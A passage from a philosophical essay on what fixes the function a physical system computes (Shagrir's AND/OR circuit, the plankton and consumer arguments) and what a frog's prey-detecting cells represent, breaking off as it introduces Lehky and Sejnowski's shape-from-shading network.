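Piccinini has another answer to this version. He holds that computing systems normally perform their *maximal task*, the task that uses all their functionally distinct inputs and outputs. A device that distinguished three levels when its users needed only two would be unnecessarily expensive and awkward to build. The circuit therefore computes the three-valued function in the first three columns of the table, and AND and OR are simplified descriptions of it.

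This is a natural view of a circuit on a bench, because the three-valued table predicts every position of the arm and the other two tables don't. Fresco and colleagues accept that it could be right but doubt that systems always perform their maximal task. They note that the arithmetic unit in a computer's processor has extra inputs for selecting an operation, so it rarely uses everything it can do at once, and that natural selection doesn't guarantee optimal design. The arithmetic unit is weak evidence, since we can treat the selecting inputs as part of one large function that the unit always computes. The point about selection is better, because an animal might inherit a three-level circuit from ancestors that needed all three levels and have a use for only two.

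### Plankton in search of food or space

Fresco and colleagues therefore imagine a kind of plankton with two light receptors that each distinguish darkness, dim light and bright light. The animal drifts if both receptors are dark, swims upward if both receive bright light, and moves sideways otherwise. This is the pattern of Shagrir's circuit, with light in place of the input voltages and movement in place of the output voltage.

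In the first scenario, food lies near the surface, so it matters only whether the animal swims up. Upward movement counts as 1 and everything else as 0. Bright light counts as 1, while dim light and darkness both count as 0. The animal's visual and motor system then computes AND. In the second scenario, competitors crowd around the animal, so it benefits from any movement away from them. Sideways and upward movement both count as 1, as do dim and bright light, and the system computes OR.

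The receptors and fins work in exactly the same way in both scenarios, so nothing within Piccinini's limits distinguishes the two. The scenarios differ in their distal functions, which are finding food and getting away from competitors. Fresco and colleagues recommend examining the system first, then its immediate surroundings, and considering distal functions in the wider environment only if those don't settle what the system computes. They also allow the computation to change without any physical change in the system. For example, a circuit first selected because it helps with finding food computes AND, but it may acquire the function of computing OR if avoiding competitors later becomes useful as well.

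The example depends on whether sideways movement affects feeding. Fresco and colleagues describe it in the feeding scenario as part of a random exploration process, and an animal that explores presumably has a better chance of reaching food than one that drifts. If so, the difference between drifting and moving sideways matters for feeding too, and Piccinini can say that the system computes a three-valued function. AND is the better answer only if sideways movement has no effect on feeding. Such an animal is easy to imagine, so the example still shows that the maximal task can differ from the one that selection favoured.

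In *Are There Teleological Functions to Compute?*, Coelho Mollo concludes that physical systems can have the function of computing, provided that we attend to the factors that give computing systems their functions. The paper addresses a puzzle about how natural selection could favour a computation, which seems odd because selection acts on the effects of particular materials, such as light-sensitive cells, whereas computations are independent of their medium.

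Fresco and colleagues argue that distal functions can determine the computation without giving the circuit content, because functions alone don't produce content. Hearts and wings have functions but represent nothing. Many philosophers explain content in terms of functions, but most of their theories add a further condition, such as that the system tracks the same distant thing through different cues. We can therefore say what the plankton's circuit is for without saying that it represents anything. Someone who thinks computation requires content can accept all this, but loses one of the main reasons for thinking so.

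### Whether a consumer settles the matter

Jack Copeland, a philosopher at the University of Canterbury, objected to Fresco and colleagues that we may not have to look outside the plankton, because a consumer inside it could determine whether the circuit is an AND gate or an OR gate. Suppose the circuit's output goes to another part of the animal, which switches on only when the output reaches the level for upward movement. This consumer treats the two lower levels alike, so it uses the circuit as an AND gate. A consumer with a lower threshold, which also switches on for sideways movement, uses the circuit as an OR gate.

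Fresco and colleagues agree that we need to look no further if what the consumer computes is already settled. But that may be indeterminate too. For example, the consumer could be read as computing either XOR or its mirror image, XNOR, which gives 1 when the two inputs are the same. In that case, they say, it is unclear whether we can settle what either part computes without appealing to distal functions.

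This reply is weaker than it looks, because XOR and its mirror image differ only by a swap of labels, which doesn't move the consumer's threshold. A consumer that responds to medium and high in the same way groups them together, whatever we call them. Copeland's objection does fail for an animal in which no part has such a threshold and the three levels have different effects all the way to the fins, which is how Fresco and colleagues first described the plankton. Consumers therefore settle the grouping in some systems, and may often do so in real nervous systems.

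Fresco and colleagues also accept some odd consequences of giving consumers and history this role. If an animal has two consumers with different thresholds, its circuit can work as two different gates at once. Suppose half of the plankton move to another part of the world, where the consumer still helps them survive but no longer uses the circuit's output. The circuit then computes AND in the plankton that stayed and nothing in those that moved, although it is physically the same in both.

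Shagrir suggested a case to them in which a consumer appears by chance inside a plankton, as an exact duplicate of one that evolved in the plankton's relatives. The duplicate uses the circuit's output as OR, just as the evolved consumer does. But on their view, the circuit in this plankton doesn't yet have the function of computing OR, and will acquire it only if the new arrangement contributes to the animal's fitness. Someone who wants to know what a circuit is doing now may find this hard to accept, since no measurement of the plankton and one of its relatives would reveal the difference.

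### The semantic view

Shagrir thinks content settles what the circuit computes. A physical system can implement several formal structures at once, and he regards this as a matter of physical organisation, not content. But when we classify systems by what they compute, we often count only one of these structures. Suppose you and I both use machines to add numbers, and mine could also serve as a pair of OR gates. We would say our machines compute the same thing, but we would stop saying so if I began to use mine for its OR gates. Something must therefore determine which structure counts in a given setting, and Shagrir argues that the content of the system's states does this, at least in part.

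For example, if low output represents apples while medium and high both represent oranges, the circuit computes OR. If low and medium represent apples and only high represents oranges, it computes AND. Replacing apples with green things and oranges with red things wouldn't change the computation, because it depends only on which voltages represent the same thing.

Shagrir allows that functions extending into the environment might also settle whether the circuit computes AND or OR, but in 2022 he thought nobody had shown this. If a large swing of the arm reaches an apple and a medium swing doesn't, we seem to have a reason to choose AND. But a medium swing might reach small apples, and then we have to decide whether small apples count. The plankton example is an attempt to show what Shagrir thought was missing, and the doubt about sideways movement is the kind he had in mind.

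Shagrir also argues, more tentatively, that content would take priority over function if the two conflicted. Suppose that medium and high output both represent oranges, but the arm moves only when the output is high. The arm's movement is a reason to choose AND, but explaining how the device sorts apples from oranges requires OR. Shagrir points out that scientists do offer computational explanations of such abilities.

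But this example depends on the assumption that a medium output represents an orange, even though the arm treats it like an output that represents an apple. If some other part of the device responds to medium and high in the same way, that part is a consumer that gives us a functional reason to choose OR. If no part does, we need another reason to say that a medium output represents an orange. A theory on which correlation is enough for content could provide one, but such theories have a lot of trouble explaining error, as the example of the dog and the horse in poor light showed.

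Shagrir agrees that only the voltages, not their contents, affect how the circuit behaves. Some philosophers infer from this kind of insensitivity that content makes no causal difference to what we do. But Harbecke and Shagrir (2026), in *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content*, use the fact that a single physical state can realise several formal structures to argue that content can be causally relevant even though computation is insensitive to it.

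In *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, Copeland and Shagrir (2026) call computation indeterminate when a fixed physical system potentially computes several functions and there is "no fact of the matter" about which it actually computes. They think this indeterminacy may matter for neuroscience, AI and circuit design. The circuit on its own fits their definition. But Shagrir argued earlier that once the circuit is part of an animal or a robot, there is a fact of the matter, because its states have contents.

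### Whether Egan can remain a realist about computation

Shagrir's argument is a particular problem for Egan, who regards the computation as real and the cognitive content as a gloss. If the gloss helps to determine what a system computes, then the computation is partly a gloss too. According to Shagrir, both of Egan's mappings leave the computation undetermined, because the realisation function can group the voltages in different ways and the interpretation function can then assign 0 and 1 to the groups in different ways.

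He illustrates the second problem with a gate whose output is high if either input is high. Two robots contain identical copies of this gate, and in each robot the inputs come from sensors on the left and right sides of the grasping surface. In the first robot, a high voltage means that something is pressing on that side, so the gate's output is high if there is pressure on either side. We would explain what this robot's arm does by saying that the gate computes OR. In the second robot, a low voltage means pressure. The output is low only if both inputs are low, so the gate detects pressure on both sides at once, and we would explain the arm's movement by saying that the gate computes AND.

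Egan dismisses strange interpretations, such as Facchin's function on US presidents, because they don't explain anything. She can't dismiss the AND or the OR interpretation for that reason, since each explains the behaviour of one of the robots. She could leave 0 and 1 out of the theory, but then the mathematical contents would be a gloss as well, and she could no longer treat the mathematical function as part of the theory proper.

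Egan could answer with the standard from her discussion with Kirchhoff in *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, that a system computes a function if we can interpret its causal organisation as computing it. By this standard, the gate computes both AND and OR in both robots. Which description explains the movement depends on how the sensors respond to pressure, a causal fact that she can place in the ecological component of her theory. She only needs to say that pressure causes a high voltage, not that the voltage represents pressure.

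This works for the two robots because their sensors differ. It doesn't work when every stage up to the fins or the arm has three levels. Egan would then have to say that the choice between AND and OR depends on which capacity we want to explain. Curtis-Trudel accepts a similar relativity, on which a system has one computational identity under a given labelling scheme but can have another under a different scheme. Shagrir suspects that such positions are not realist enough for Egan.

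### Leaving the labels out

Dewhurst thinks we should stop looking for the facts that make a gate an AND gate. He agrees with Shagrir that the voltages don't determine whether it is one, but denies that this is part of what the gate computes. His 5-volt gate has a mirror image, which puts out 5 volts unless both inputs are at 0. If we build both into one machine and give each gate one 0-volt input and one 5-volt input, the first puts out 0 volts and the second puts out 5, so we can tell them apart without knowing which is the AND gate. Likewise, the complete table of voltages is all we need to distinguish the three-level circuit from others.

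A drawback of Dewhurst's account is that few machines compute the same thing. An adding machine with two voltage levels and one with three have different tables, so they perform different computations, even though both give the right sums. Dewhurst accepts this and calls them equivalent as algorithms instead. But no two physical devices are exactly alike, and he admits that his argument, taken to its extreme, might imply that no two ever compute the same thing. He suggests that we might rely on experts to say which physical differences matter.

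Coelho Mollo avoids part of this problem by describing the circuit without mentioning volts. As Shagrir reports, he replaces the voltage levels with arbitrary letters for classes of states that the system responds to in the same way. The three-level circuit then has a *functional profile* in which A and A give A, A and B give B, and so on. A device made of different materials could share this profile. Since the letters are arbitrary, Dewhurst's gate and its mirror image seem to have the same profile when we consider each alone. A three-level device and a two-level device still have different profiles, and Coelho Mollo thinks they should, because the three-level device can do more.

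Shagrir replies by imagining a factory that makes sensors, all of which do their job by computing the same two-valued function. Someone later discovers that a few of them also distinguish a third level, which plays no part in the job. Shagrir thinks we would still say all the sensors compute the same thing. That does seem to be how engineers would talk, and it counts against both the maximal task and functional profiles.

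Neal Anderson and Piccinini developed a new account in 2024. Kersten (2026), in a review, *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, explains that its most important condition concerns information. A physical state must carry the same amount of information as the computational state it maps to, so that nothing is lost in moving from the physical description to the computational one. If we apply this to Shagrir's circuit, it seems to favour the three-valued function. Suppose that all nine pairs of inputs are equally likely. The output is then low with probability 1/9, medium with probability 7/9 and high with probability 1/9, and its entropy is

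−(1/9) log₂(1/9) − (7/9) log₂(7/9) − (1/9) log₂(1/9) ≈ 0.99 bits

On either two-valued reading, one value has probability 1/9 and the other 8/9. The entropy is about 0.50 bits, so grouping discards roughly half of the information in the output. Swapping 0 and 1 discards none, so we can't use a condition of this kind to decide which label is correct. To apply the condition, we must also have already decided that the physical difference between low and medium matters.

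Shagrir counts Colin Klein, along with Anderson and Piccinini, among those who exclude the labels from computational theories. Klein's paper is titled *Computational Individuation: Isomorphism, Not Indeterminacy*, and the tables for AND and OR are indeed isomorphic, since exchanging 0 and 1 throughout turns either one into the other. This is a good reason not to worry about the labels, but it doesn't remove the problem of grouping. Shagrir's second circuit computes XOR on one grouping and OR on the other, and no exchange of 0 and 1 turns XOR into OR.

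The dispute is partly about the word "compute". Dewhurst accepts that the context determines which logical operation helps to explain what a larger system does. Shagrir says the circuit computes that operation, whereas Dewhurst applies the word only to the pattern of voltages. They agree that the circuit by itself doesn't determine whether the operation is AND or OR.

### Tasks that someone else has set

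We have so far inferred the circuit's task from facts about the system, such as the levels it distinguishes or the effects that selection favoured. Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, considers whether a task could be independent of the mechanism that performs it. Her example is an experiment that the psychologist Saul Sternberg reported in the 1960s. Participants received a list of numbers and, after a delay, a test number. They pulled one lever if the test number had been on the list and another if it had not. The numbers and the instructions determined which lever was correct, regardless of what happened in the participants' brains.

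Rumana holds that a task consists of a situation like this one together with the standard of correctness that arises from it. The alternative is that a task is simply what a mechanism does, as with Piccinini's maximal task, or what selection shaped it to do, as with the plankton's distal functions.

The choice matters for the mechanistic account. Piccinini and Carl Craver have argued that psychologists who break an ability down into steps are giving an incomplete sketch of a mechanism. Rumana replies that if tasks are independent of mechanisms, these psychologists are also explaining how people's responses meet a standard that is not part of the mechanism. She defends only this conditional claim and expects many philosophers of science to reject independent tasks because such tasks involve abstract things such as numbers and norms of accuracy.

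Sternberg's experiment also shows that an independent task can be compatible with more than one procedure. His participants took as long to answer when the number had been on the list as when it had not, so he inferred that they compared it with every item before answering. If they had stopped at the first match, a list of five would have required three comparisons on average when the number was there and five when it was not. Both procedures lead to the correct lever, so he needed the response times to choose between them.

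The same is true of Shagrir's arm. Suppose each input comes from a button, and the voltage is low when nobody presses it, medium for a light press and high for a firm one. One engineer might require the arm to pass 90 degrees only when someone presses both buttons firmly, and count any smaller movement as staying put. Another might require it to pass 45 degrees when someone presses either button at all. The same arm meets both requirements, and the first engineer can treat its circuit as AND while the second treats it as OR. Each requirement defines what counts as success. To conclude that the circuit itself computes AND for the first engineer and OR for the second, we also have to accept that how a system is used helps determine what it computes.

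### What the inputs are about

Even if the circuit in the food-seeking plankton computes AND, we still don't know what its inputs represent. Bright light on a receptor usually means that the surface is near and, in this environment, that food is near too. An input of 1 could therefore represent bright light, the surface or food, and the truth table for AND is the same in each case. The semantic view requires only that darkness and dim light share a content that bright light lacks.

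Another of Shagrir's circuits computes AND, but knowing this doesn't tell us which voltages stand for 1. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if either is low, and medium otherwise. It computes AND whether we count medium as 0, along with low, or as 1, along with high. When both inputs are medium, the output is medium too, so the circuit takes 0 and 0 to 0 on the first reading and 1 and 1 to 1 on the second.

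A diver's lamp that makes the plankton swim up where there is no food is like the lamp under the thermostat. The plankton's circuit has computed AND correctly, but its inputs were inaccurate if they represent food, though not if they represent bright light.

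## The frog's prey detector: what a feeding task settles about content

Philosophers have argued for decades about the frog, a real animal in much the same position as the invented plankton. A frog catches insects by darting out its tongue, and certain cells in its visual system help trigger the strike. The cells respond to a visual pattern, and the frog gets a meal, so we can ask whether the cells represent the pattern or the meal. In this section, "task" means getting fed, which is an outcome in the world.

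### What the cells respond to

For their 1959 paper *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues recorded from single fibres of the frog's optic nerve, which connects the eye to the brain. They looked for the stimulus that produced the most activity in each fibre, then tried to isolate the aspect of it that mattered, so that changing everything else made little difference. For the most part, the fibres responded to the local pattern of light and dark, not the amount of light.

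They found four types of fibre, and were tempted to call one type "bug perceivers". These fibres respond best when a small dark object enters the part of the scene they cover, stops, and then moves about intermittently. In a passage reproduced in Active Archives' *A system for detecting an accessible bug*, they add that neither a change in lighting nor a moving background, such as a picture of grass and flowers, affects the response, and that the background alone produces none. The frog's behaviour fits these findings. Heeger, in *Perception Lecture Notes*, quotes their remark that a frog will starve to death surrounded by food if the food isn't moving.

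Later work on toads got closer to the strike. doc.surf's *vision in toads* describes how Jörg-Peter Ewert put a toad in a small glass cylinder, moved a strip of cardboard around the outside, and measured how often the toad turned towards it. Common toads prefer a strip that moves lengthwise, as a worm does, to one that moves at right angles to its length. T5-2 cells in the optic tectum, a visual area of the midbrain, similarly respond more to strips that move lengthwise.

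*Behavior-Correlated Properties of Tectal Neurons in Freely Moving Toads* describes recordings made while toads hunted. The tectal cells responded best to prey-like objects, such as worm-like strips, and fired before the toad turned or snapped. When the researchers damaged a neighbouring region, the cells stopped distinguishing between shapes, and so did the toads when hunting. This is better evidence than a correlation would be that hunting depends on the pathway these cells belong to. The cells' peak firing rate also varied with the toad's motivation and attention, so it carries information about the toad as well as the prey.

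Neuroscientists describe such cells in representational terms. Wang and Arbib (1991), for example, write that the firing of a T5-2 cell signals a worm-like stimulus in its visual field. Philosophers have proposed several other accounts of what these cells represent, and they often discuss the frog's optic fibres and the toad's tectal cells as though they were a single "prey detector".

### When the frog would be mistaken

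For the frog, the main candidates are "fly", "food" and "small dark moving thing". All of them fit an ordinary successful strike, so we have to compare them in unusual cases:

| What sets off the strike | "Fly" | "Food" | "Small dark moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| an ordinary fly | correct | correct | correct |
| an edible flying beetle | mistaken | correct | correct |
| a fly that frogs can't digest | correct | mistaken | correct |
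| a scrap of dark paper in the wind | mistaken | mistaken | correct |
| nothing (the cell fires by chance) | mistaken | mistaken | mistaken |

Another possible content for the toad's cells is "worm-like moving stimulus". A toad that snaps at Ewert's cardboard makes no mistake if this is the content, but it does if the content is "food". With the worm-like content, the cells would still misrepresent a strip's shape if brain damage made them fire at a strip moving at right angles to its length.

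The starving frog is different because its prey-detecting cells do not fire. It has failed to detect food, but we can say it has misrepresented something only if we take the lack of firing to represent that no food is there.

### How Shea gets from feeding to food

In Shea's account of content, *varitel semantics*, an outcome is a *robust outcome function* of a system if the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of external conditions that could affect success. For example, a frog catches flies that appear in different places and move in different ways. A ball that constantly shakes itself might reach the bottom of a crater from many starting points, but this outcome doesn't qualify because the ball's behaviour doesn't depend on any input.

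An outcome is a *stabilised function* if producing it has systematically contributed to the evolutionary success of such systems, to a disposition the system has learned, or to the survival of the individual organism. Catching flies helped the frog's ancestors survive and reproduce.

A *task function* is a robust outcome function that is either stabilised or deliberately designed. Catching a fly at a particular place is therefore a task function of the frog. A duplicate frog that lightning assembled by chance would have no task functions at first, and its cells would have no content. It would acquire both once catching flies had kept it alive for a while. Shea accepts this result because he thinks nothing before then makes one of the duplicate's habits a success and another a failure.

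The other half of the account concerns the relations that a system can use to achieve its task functions. One such *exploitable relation* is correlation. If R is the firing of the frog's cell and C is some condition in the world, R carries information about C when

P(C | R) ≠ P(C)

If the cell's firing (R) correlates with a condition C, the probability of C when the cell fires differs from its overall probability. An animal can exploit this correlation only if R consistently raises the probability of C, or consistently lowers it, within some region and for a single underlying reason. Otherwise the animal could not use past cases as a guide to new ones.

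R raises the probability of a fly, of food and of a small dark moving thing, so we need a way to choose which of these it represents. Shea uses *unmediated explanatory information*, or UE information, which is the correlational information that plays an unmediated role in explaining how the system performs its task functions by carrying out an algorithm. According to Shea, if a state carries UE information about a condition, it represents that condition. R's correlation with small dark moving things explains the evolution of the strike only if we add that such things tend to be nutritious where frogs live. We don't need that step if we cite R's correlation with nutritious flying objects.

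It doesn't matter that R correlates more strongly with small dark moving things than with food. Suppose 99 of 100 strikes are at small dark moving things, and 60 of those things are food. If the cells became perfectly reliable about small dark moving things, the frog would hit one more of them and gain about 0.6 of a meal on average. If they became perfectly reliable about food, it would gain 40 meals. Shea suggests a test of this kind as evidence of content, though not as part of its definition. The test is to find the correlation whose strengthening most improves the system's performance of its task.

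The same reasoning rules out the pattern of light on the retina as the content, since that pattern explains the frog's success only because it correlates with something at the place where the tongue lands. Shea also rejects a list of the species the frog's ancestors happened to eat, because such lists make poor causal explanations. He rejects "something that promotes fitness" because it only restates what we wanted to explain. Cells that respond to different places direct the tongue to different places, so he thinks each cell represents prey at the place it responds to, not just prey somewhere nearby.

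In his book, Shea leaves the content undecided between "fly" and "nutritious flying object", since both explain the frog's success equally well, though Egan, like many readers, takes his answer to be the latter. Shea also leaves open exactly which insects count as flies. He finds this acceptable in a simple system, and sometimes uses the word "flyish" to cover the possibilities.

### Neander's cells and Millikan's consumers

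Shea belongs to a tradition called *teleosemantics*, which explains content through teleofunctions. Its members disagree about what the frog represents because they disagree about which functions matter. Coelho Mollo, in *Why go for a computation-based approach to cognitive representation*, distinguishes a version based on the functions of the parts of the system that produce a representation from one based on the functions of the parts that use it.

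Karen Neander, the leading defender of the first version, argued that a state's content depends on what the state has the function of responding to. On this view, according to a review of her 2017 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the frog's cells carry the content "this is a small dark moving thing" because they respond to the visual features of bugs. She used the neuroscience of the toad's T5-2 cells to argue that their content is "worm-like moving stimulus". These cells respond to moving worm-like objects even when the objects aren't food, and they don't respond to food that doesn't look like a moving worm.

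Neander also argued that when a frog snaps at a dark scrap of paper, its detection mechanism hasn't malfunctioned, so we shouldn't count the response as an error. Shea replies that a function can extend into the environment, so a system can fail to perform it even when every internal part works properly. For example, if the function of the thermostat with a lamp under it is to keep the room warm, it fails to do so even though none of its parts is broken.

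Shea also argues that the contents Neander assigns to the toad's states explain failure poorly. If a toad moves to a place full of small dark moving things that aren't flies, then on Shea's account it goes hungry because it keeps misrepresenting them as prey. Neander can explain this too: the toad correctly detects small dark moving things, but the ones in the new place aren't edible. This explanation is just as informative, even though it doesn't involve misrepresentation. Shea's better point is that he and Neander are explaining different things. The experiments with cardboard strips show how the toad picks out its prey, and we can ask how an animal detects something without assuming that it represents only the features it uses to detect it.

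Ruth Millikan is the best-known defender of the second version. She holds that a state's content is the condition that explains how its consumer's behaviour led to survival and reproduction in the past. Swallowing small, dark things benefited the frog's ancestors only when those things were food, so on her view the cells represent food. This lets Millikan count the strike at the paper as a mistake even though every part of the frog is working normally.

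Shea follows Millikan closely here, but he doesn't require a separate consumer, and he adds that the state must carry correlational information about what it represents. Dropping the separate consumer matters in more complicated brains, where a signal may have many users. He concedes in his replies that having many users would affect the frog's case too. An early visual signal usually serves several purposes, and the more it serves, the better the case for a content like "little black thing". A fibre that helped the frog both catch flies and avoid pebbles could hardly represent food. The philosophers' answer "food" therefore depends partly on a simplified frog, in which the signal leads straight to the tongue.

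### Whether "unmediated" is a matter of taste

Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, argues that Shea's account of content still depends on theorists' interests. She agrees that the correlations Shea relies on are objective, but thinks there are too many of them. A fly causes R to fire, and so does a small dark moving thing or a nutritious flying object. All three are real dependence relations, and she sees nothing in the world that makes the third more direct than the others. It seems more direct only because we have already described the frog's task as getting nutrients. That description makes an explanation that mentions nutrients simpler and more transparent to us, but a naturalistic theory can't let our preference for transparency determine content.

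Shea anticipated some of this in his book. He assumes a realist view of explanation, on which causal-explanatory relations are objective, and says that if they depended on our interests, the same would be true in every science. That doesn't answer Egan, who grants that the relations are objective and asks why one of them is privileged.

Shea's later reply specifies that "unmediated" describes how a condition relates to the stabilising of the behaviour, not how it relates to the cell. Once the frog has swallowed a fly, the fly's black colour plays no part in keeping the frog alive. Shea compares this to weighing an object. The object's volume may correlate with its mass, but the mass tips the scales, regardless of which property makes for an easier explanation.

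This reply rebuts the charge that the distinction exists only in the minds of theorists. Egan's three statements are about what makes the cell fire. That is the dark, moving shape, since a fly's nutritional value has no effect on the frog's retina. Shea is asking what made the strike worth having, and the answer is the fly's nutritional value. Both questions have objective answers, but this doesn't show that the answer to the second determines content, and Neander's account is in effect an answer to the first. Shea chooses the second because he wants content to explain why behaviour succeeds or fails. Egan can reply that this is exactly the kind of explanatory purpose she had in mind.

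Her objection also applies when we ask how detailed the content should be. The flies that kept frogs alive were not poisonous, contained proteins that frogs need and moved slowly enough to catch. All of these facts helped cause the frogs' survival, yet Shea leaves them out of the content on the grounds that good explanations generalise across many events and omit such details. It is less clear that the causal facts alone determine how much detail to include.

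Egan makes the same point about the frog as about the edge filter, and it would apply even if Shea could single out one content. She argues that once we have cited the history of the strike, the correlation between R and food, and the way R controls the tongue, saying that R *represents* food adds only a convenient label. Shea answers that we can't determine from correlations alone which of a system's robust outcomes count as successes, and that his account identifies them from the history of stabilisation. But Egan can cite that history too, because we can describe it without mentioning content.

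Shea says in the book that anyone who accepts all these facts has conceded everything he needs and is only disputing the word "representation". Egan denies that the dispute is verbal. She has shown that we can state the explanation without the word, but this doesn't make the content unreal. A ball is still round even if we explain why it rolls by describing the positions of points on its surface. Shea claims that robust outcomes, stabilisation and exploitable internal states tend to occur together for a reason, so finding them together supports many further predictions. If that is right, "represents food" picks out a real pattern, whether or not an explanation has to mention it.

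Hacohen (2022) takes a middle position in *What Are Neural Representations?*. On this view, a neural state represents something relative to an explanation if the state can track that thing and the explanation adequately accounts for some ability of the system partly by citing this tracking. Hacohen's example is the reflex that keeps our gaze steady when we move our heads. Relative to the standard explanation of this reflex, certain nerve fibres represent the speed of the head because the explanation depends on their tracking it.

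If we apply this view to the toad, its cells can represent a worm-like stimulus when we are explaining how it tells prey from other objects, and food when we are explaining how it stays alive. Neander and Shea could then both be right. The drawback is that whether a toad that snaps at cardboard is mistaken depends on what we are explaining. Hacohen accepts that this violates the usual requirements of naturalism, but doesn't think that is a good enough reason to reject the view.

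### Functions that fix content and functions that fix only computation

Piccinini thinks a system can compute without representing anything, but he still uses functions to explain what representations are. In *Situated Neural Representations* (2022), he uses the same idea of a function as in his account of computation, where a function is a regular contribution to an organism's goals. On this view, a nervous system's function is to control the organism's behaviour, which it does by building a simulation of the body and its surroundings, updating it with new information and using it to guide action.

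A state of the simulation has the function of tracking something, such as a dog in front of the animal, and its content is the information it has the function of carrying. Piccinini considers a system's surroundings only as far as its receptors and muscles when he says what it computes, but he includes the dog when he says what it represents.

Piccinini thinks the dispute about the frog matters less than philosophers suppose. In his view, neural states don't need contents as precise as those of sentences, and it makes no difference whether we say "fly", "food" or "small dark moving entity" as long as these labels apply to the same things in the frog's natural surroundings. But he admits in a footnote that they may not, since frogs eat much more than flies.

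The problem is worse for "food" and "small dark moving thing". Wang and Ewert, in *Configurational pattern discrimination in toads*, suggest that toads gradually stop responding to a repeated stimulus partly so that they don't keep approaching windblown leaves or objects floating on water. If toads needed this protection, then some prey-like objects weren't prey even where toads evolved. Such an object can fit the second label but not the first, so whether the toad is mistaken in approaching it depends on which label is correct.

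Piccinini also gives an account of misrepresentation that suits richer minds than the toad's. An animal that takes a horse for a cow on a dark night misrepresents the horse because its cow representation predicts what it will see and hear next less well than its horse representation would. On this account, a toad that snaps at cardboard is mistaken only if it has another representation that would fit the cardboard better, and it may not have one. It is also unclear whether the frog's optic fibres belong to a simulation, because Piccinini requires representations to be able to guide behaviour when nothing in the outside world is activating them.

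Coelho Mollo considers a more cautious use of functions, in which they determine what a system computes but not what it represents. He describes the objection that evolution can't choose between "insect", "food" and "moving dark spot", since a toad whose cells had any of these contents would have done equally well. He doesn't decide whether the objection succeeds. But he points out that it wouldn't affect the claim that the toad's circuit has the function of turning certain patterns of input into certain patterns of output, because we can describe these patterns without mentioning insects or food. (As the plankton showed, we may still have to ask which differences between the inputs matter.)

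Like the edge filter, a healthy toad can misrepresent something without miscomputing, for example when it snaps at cardboard. A toad with brain damage that snaps at the wrong shapes is miscomputing, but its cells could still represent food correctly by luck if a real insect is there.

Coelho Mollo also discusses Robert Cummins and Tyler Burge's objection to using evolution to explain content. They object that an animal can represent things accurately without behaving successfully, or the reverse. Suppose our earlier frog strikes 100 times and catches food 60 times, while a cautious frog strikes 50 times and catches food 48 times. The cautious frog is right 96 per cent of the time instead of 60, but it gets 12 fewer meals. If striking takes little energy and carries little risk, evolution will favour the less accurate frog. This shows that evolution doesn't always reward accuracy, but not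 that the frogs' cells fail to represent food. We have to assume that they do represent food before we can call the cautious frog more accurate.

The more serious difficulty for content concerns cells in the middle of a long chain of processing. Rosa Cao argues that evolution acts on the animal's behaviour, to which any one of these cells contributes very little. The specific function of such a cell might be just to respond to its neighbours, which would give it a content like "upstream neuron active". Coelho Mollo thinks we can still work out what each cell contributes to the computation by breaking the process down into steps. He leaves open whether we should then look among those steps for states with useful relations to the environment, or say that only whole brains or animals have representations. His proposal therefore doesn't settle whether the toad's cells represent food, whereas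 Piccinini's is meant to explain both what neural states represent and what makes them representations.

### Which contents survive

We can test whether content depends on what makes behaviour succeed by considering an animal that relies on a cue unrelated to its success. Shea imagines a rainforest frog that lays its eggs in small pools of water, almost all of which are in pitcher plants. It finds the pools by the look and smell of the plants. Shea says that the frog's internal state represents water, because its eggs would do just as well in a pool somewhere else. Some philosophers think that a state represents whatever explains the regularities in its input, which here is the pitcher plant. But it would be odd to call a frog mistaken for laying its eggs in a pool somewhere else, as their view implies.

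Paul Pietroski imagines a less comfortable case for Shea's account, in which creatures called kimus like the red light of the setting sun and climb hills at dusk to see it. This keeps them away from snorfs, predators that hunt in the valleys. No living kimu has ever encountered a snorf. Pietroski thinks the kimus' visual states represent red, but Shea's account implies that, if kimus are simple enough, the states represent the direction in which there are no snorfs. Shea distrusts our intuitions here because we tend to imagine creatures that consciously enjoy the colour. Even so, the content assigned to these states depends heavily on Shea's rule, since Neander would reach a different answer from the same facts.

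The feeding task rules out some contents on its own. The frog's cells don't represent the brightness of the day or the flowers in the background, because changes in these neither affect the cells' response nor explain how the frog gets fed. The task also gives us a reason to say that food matters to the frog and blackness doesn't. But to conclude that the cells represent food, we also have to accept that content depends on the causes of success and not on the features that trigger the cells. Otherwise, "small dark moving thing" remains a good description of what the frog's cells represent, and "worm-like moving stimulus" of what the toad's cells represent.

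Even if we accept it, we can't decide whether the detector's state represents "fly" or "nutritious flying object". A frog that catches an edible beetle has made a mistake if the content is "fly" but not if it is "nutritious flying object", and the frog is fed in either case.

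## A network that recovers shape from shading: units that look like edge detectors

Lettvin and his colleagues were tempted to name the frog's "bug perceivers" after what made them fire, and neuroscientists have named cells in the visual cortex of mammals in the same way. In 1962 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that neurons in a cat's visual cortex respond better to bars and edges at a particular angle than to spots of light. Researchers generally assumed that these neurons detect the boundaries of objects. Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, cast doubt on this assumption. The hidden units of their small artificial network came to respond much as Hubel and Wiesel's neurons do, although the network had learned to work out how surfaces curve, not to find edges.

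For this network, "task" means the input-output function that Lehky and Sejnowski trained it to compute.

### From an image to a curvature

At any point, a smooth surface curves most in one direction and least in the direction at right angles to it. The curvatures in these two directions are the *principal curvatures*. A drinking glass curves around its side but not along its length, so one of its principal curvatures is zero, while those of a ball are equal. The network's task was to determine both principal curvatures and the direction of the larger one from an image of a small patch of surface, wherever the light came from.

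Sejnowski and Lehky (1987), in *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing*, course notes on the same work, describe how they built the network. It has three layers:

- The *input layer* has 122 units in two overlapping grids of 61. Each unit applies Marr's filter to one part of the image, and the two grids have opposite signs.
- The *hidden layer* has 27 units.
- The *output layer* has 24 units in four rows of six. Units in different columns prefer different directions of curvature. Two rows are for the larger principal curvature and two for the smaller, and in each pair one row responds to convex surfaces and the other to concave ones.

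Many combinations of curvature and direction produce the same activation in a single output unit, so the direction has to be read from the pattern across a row of units, much as we can tell colours apart only by comparing the responses of three kinds of receptor in the eye.

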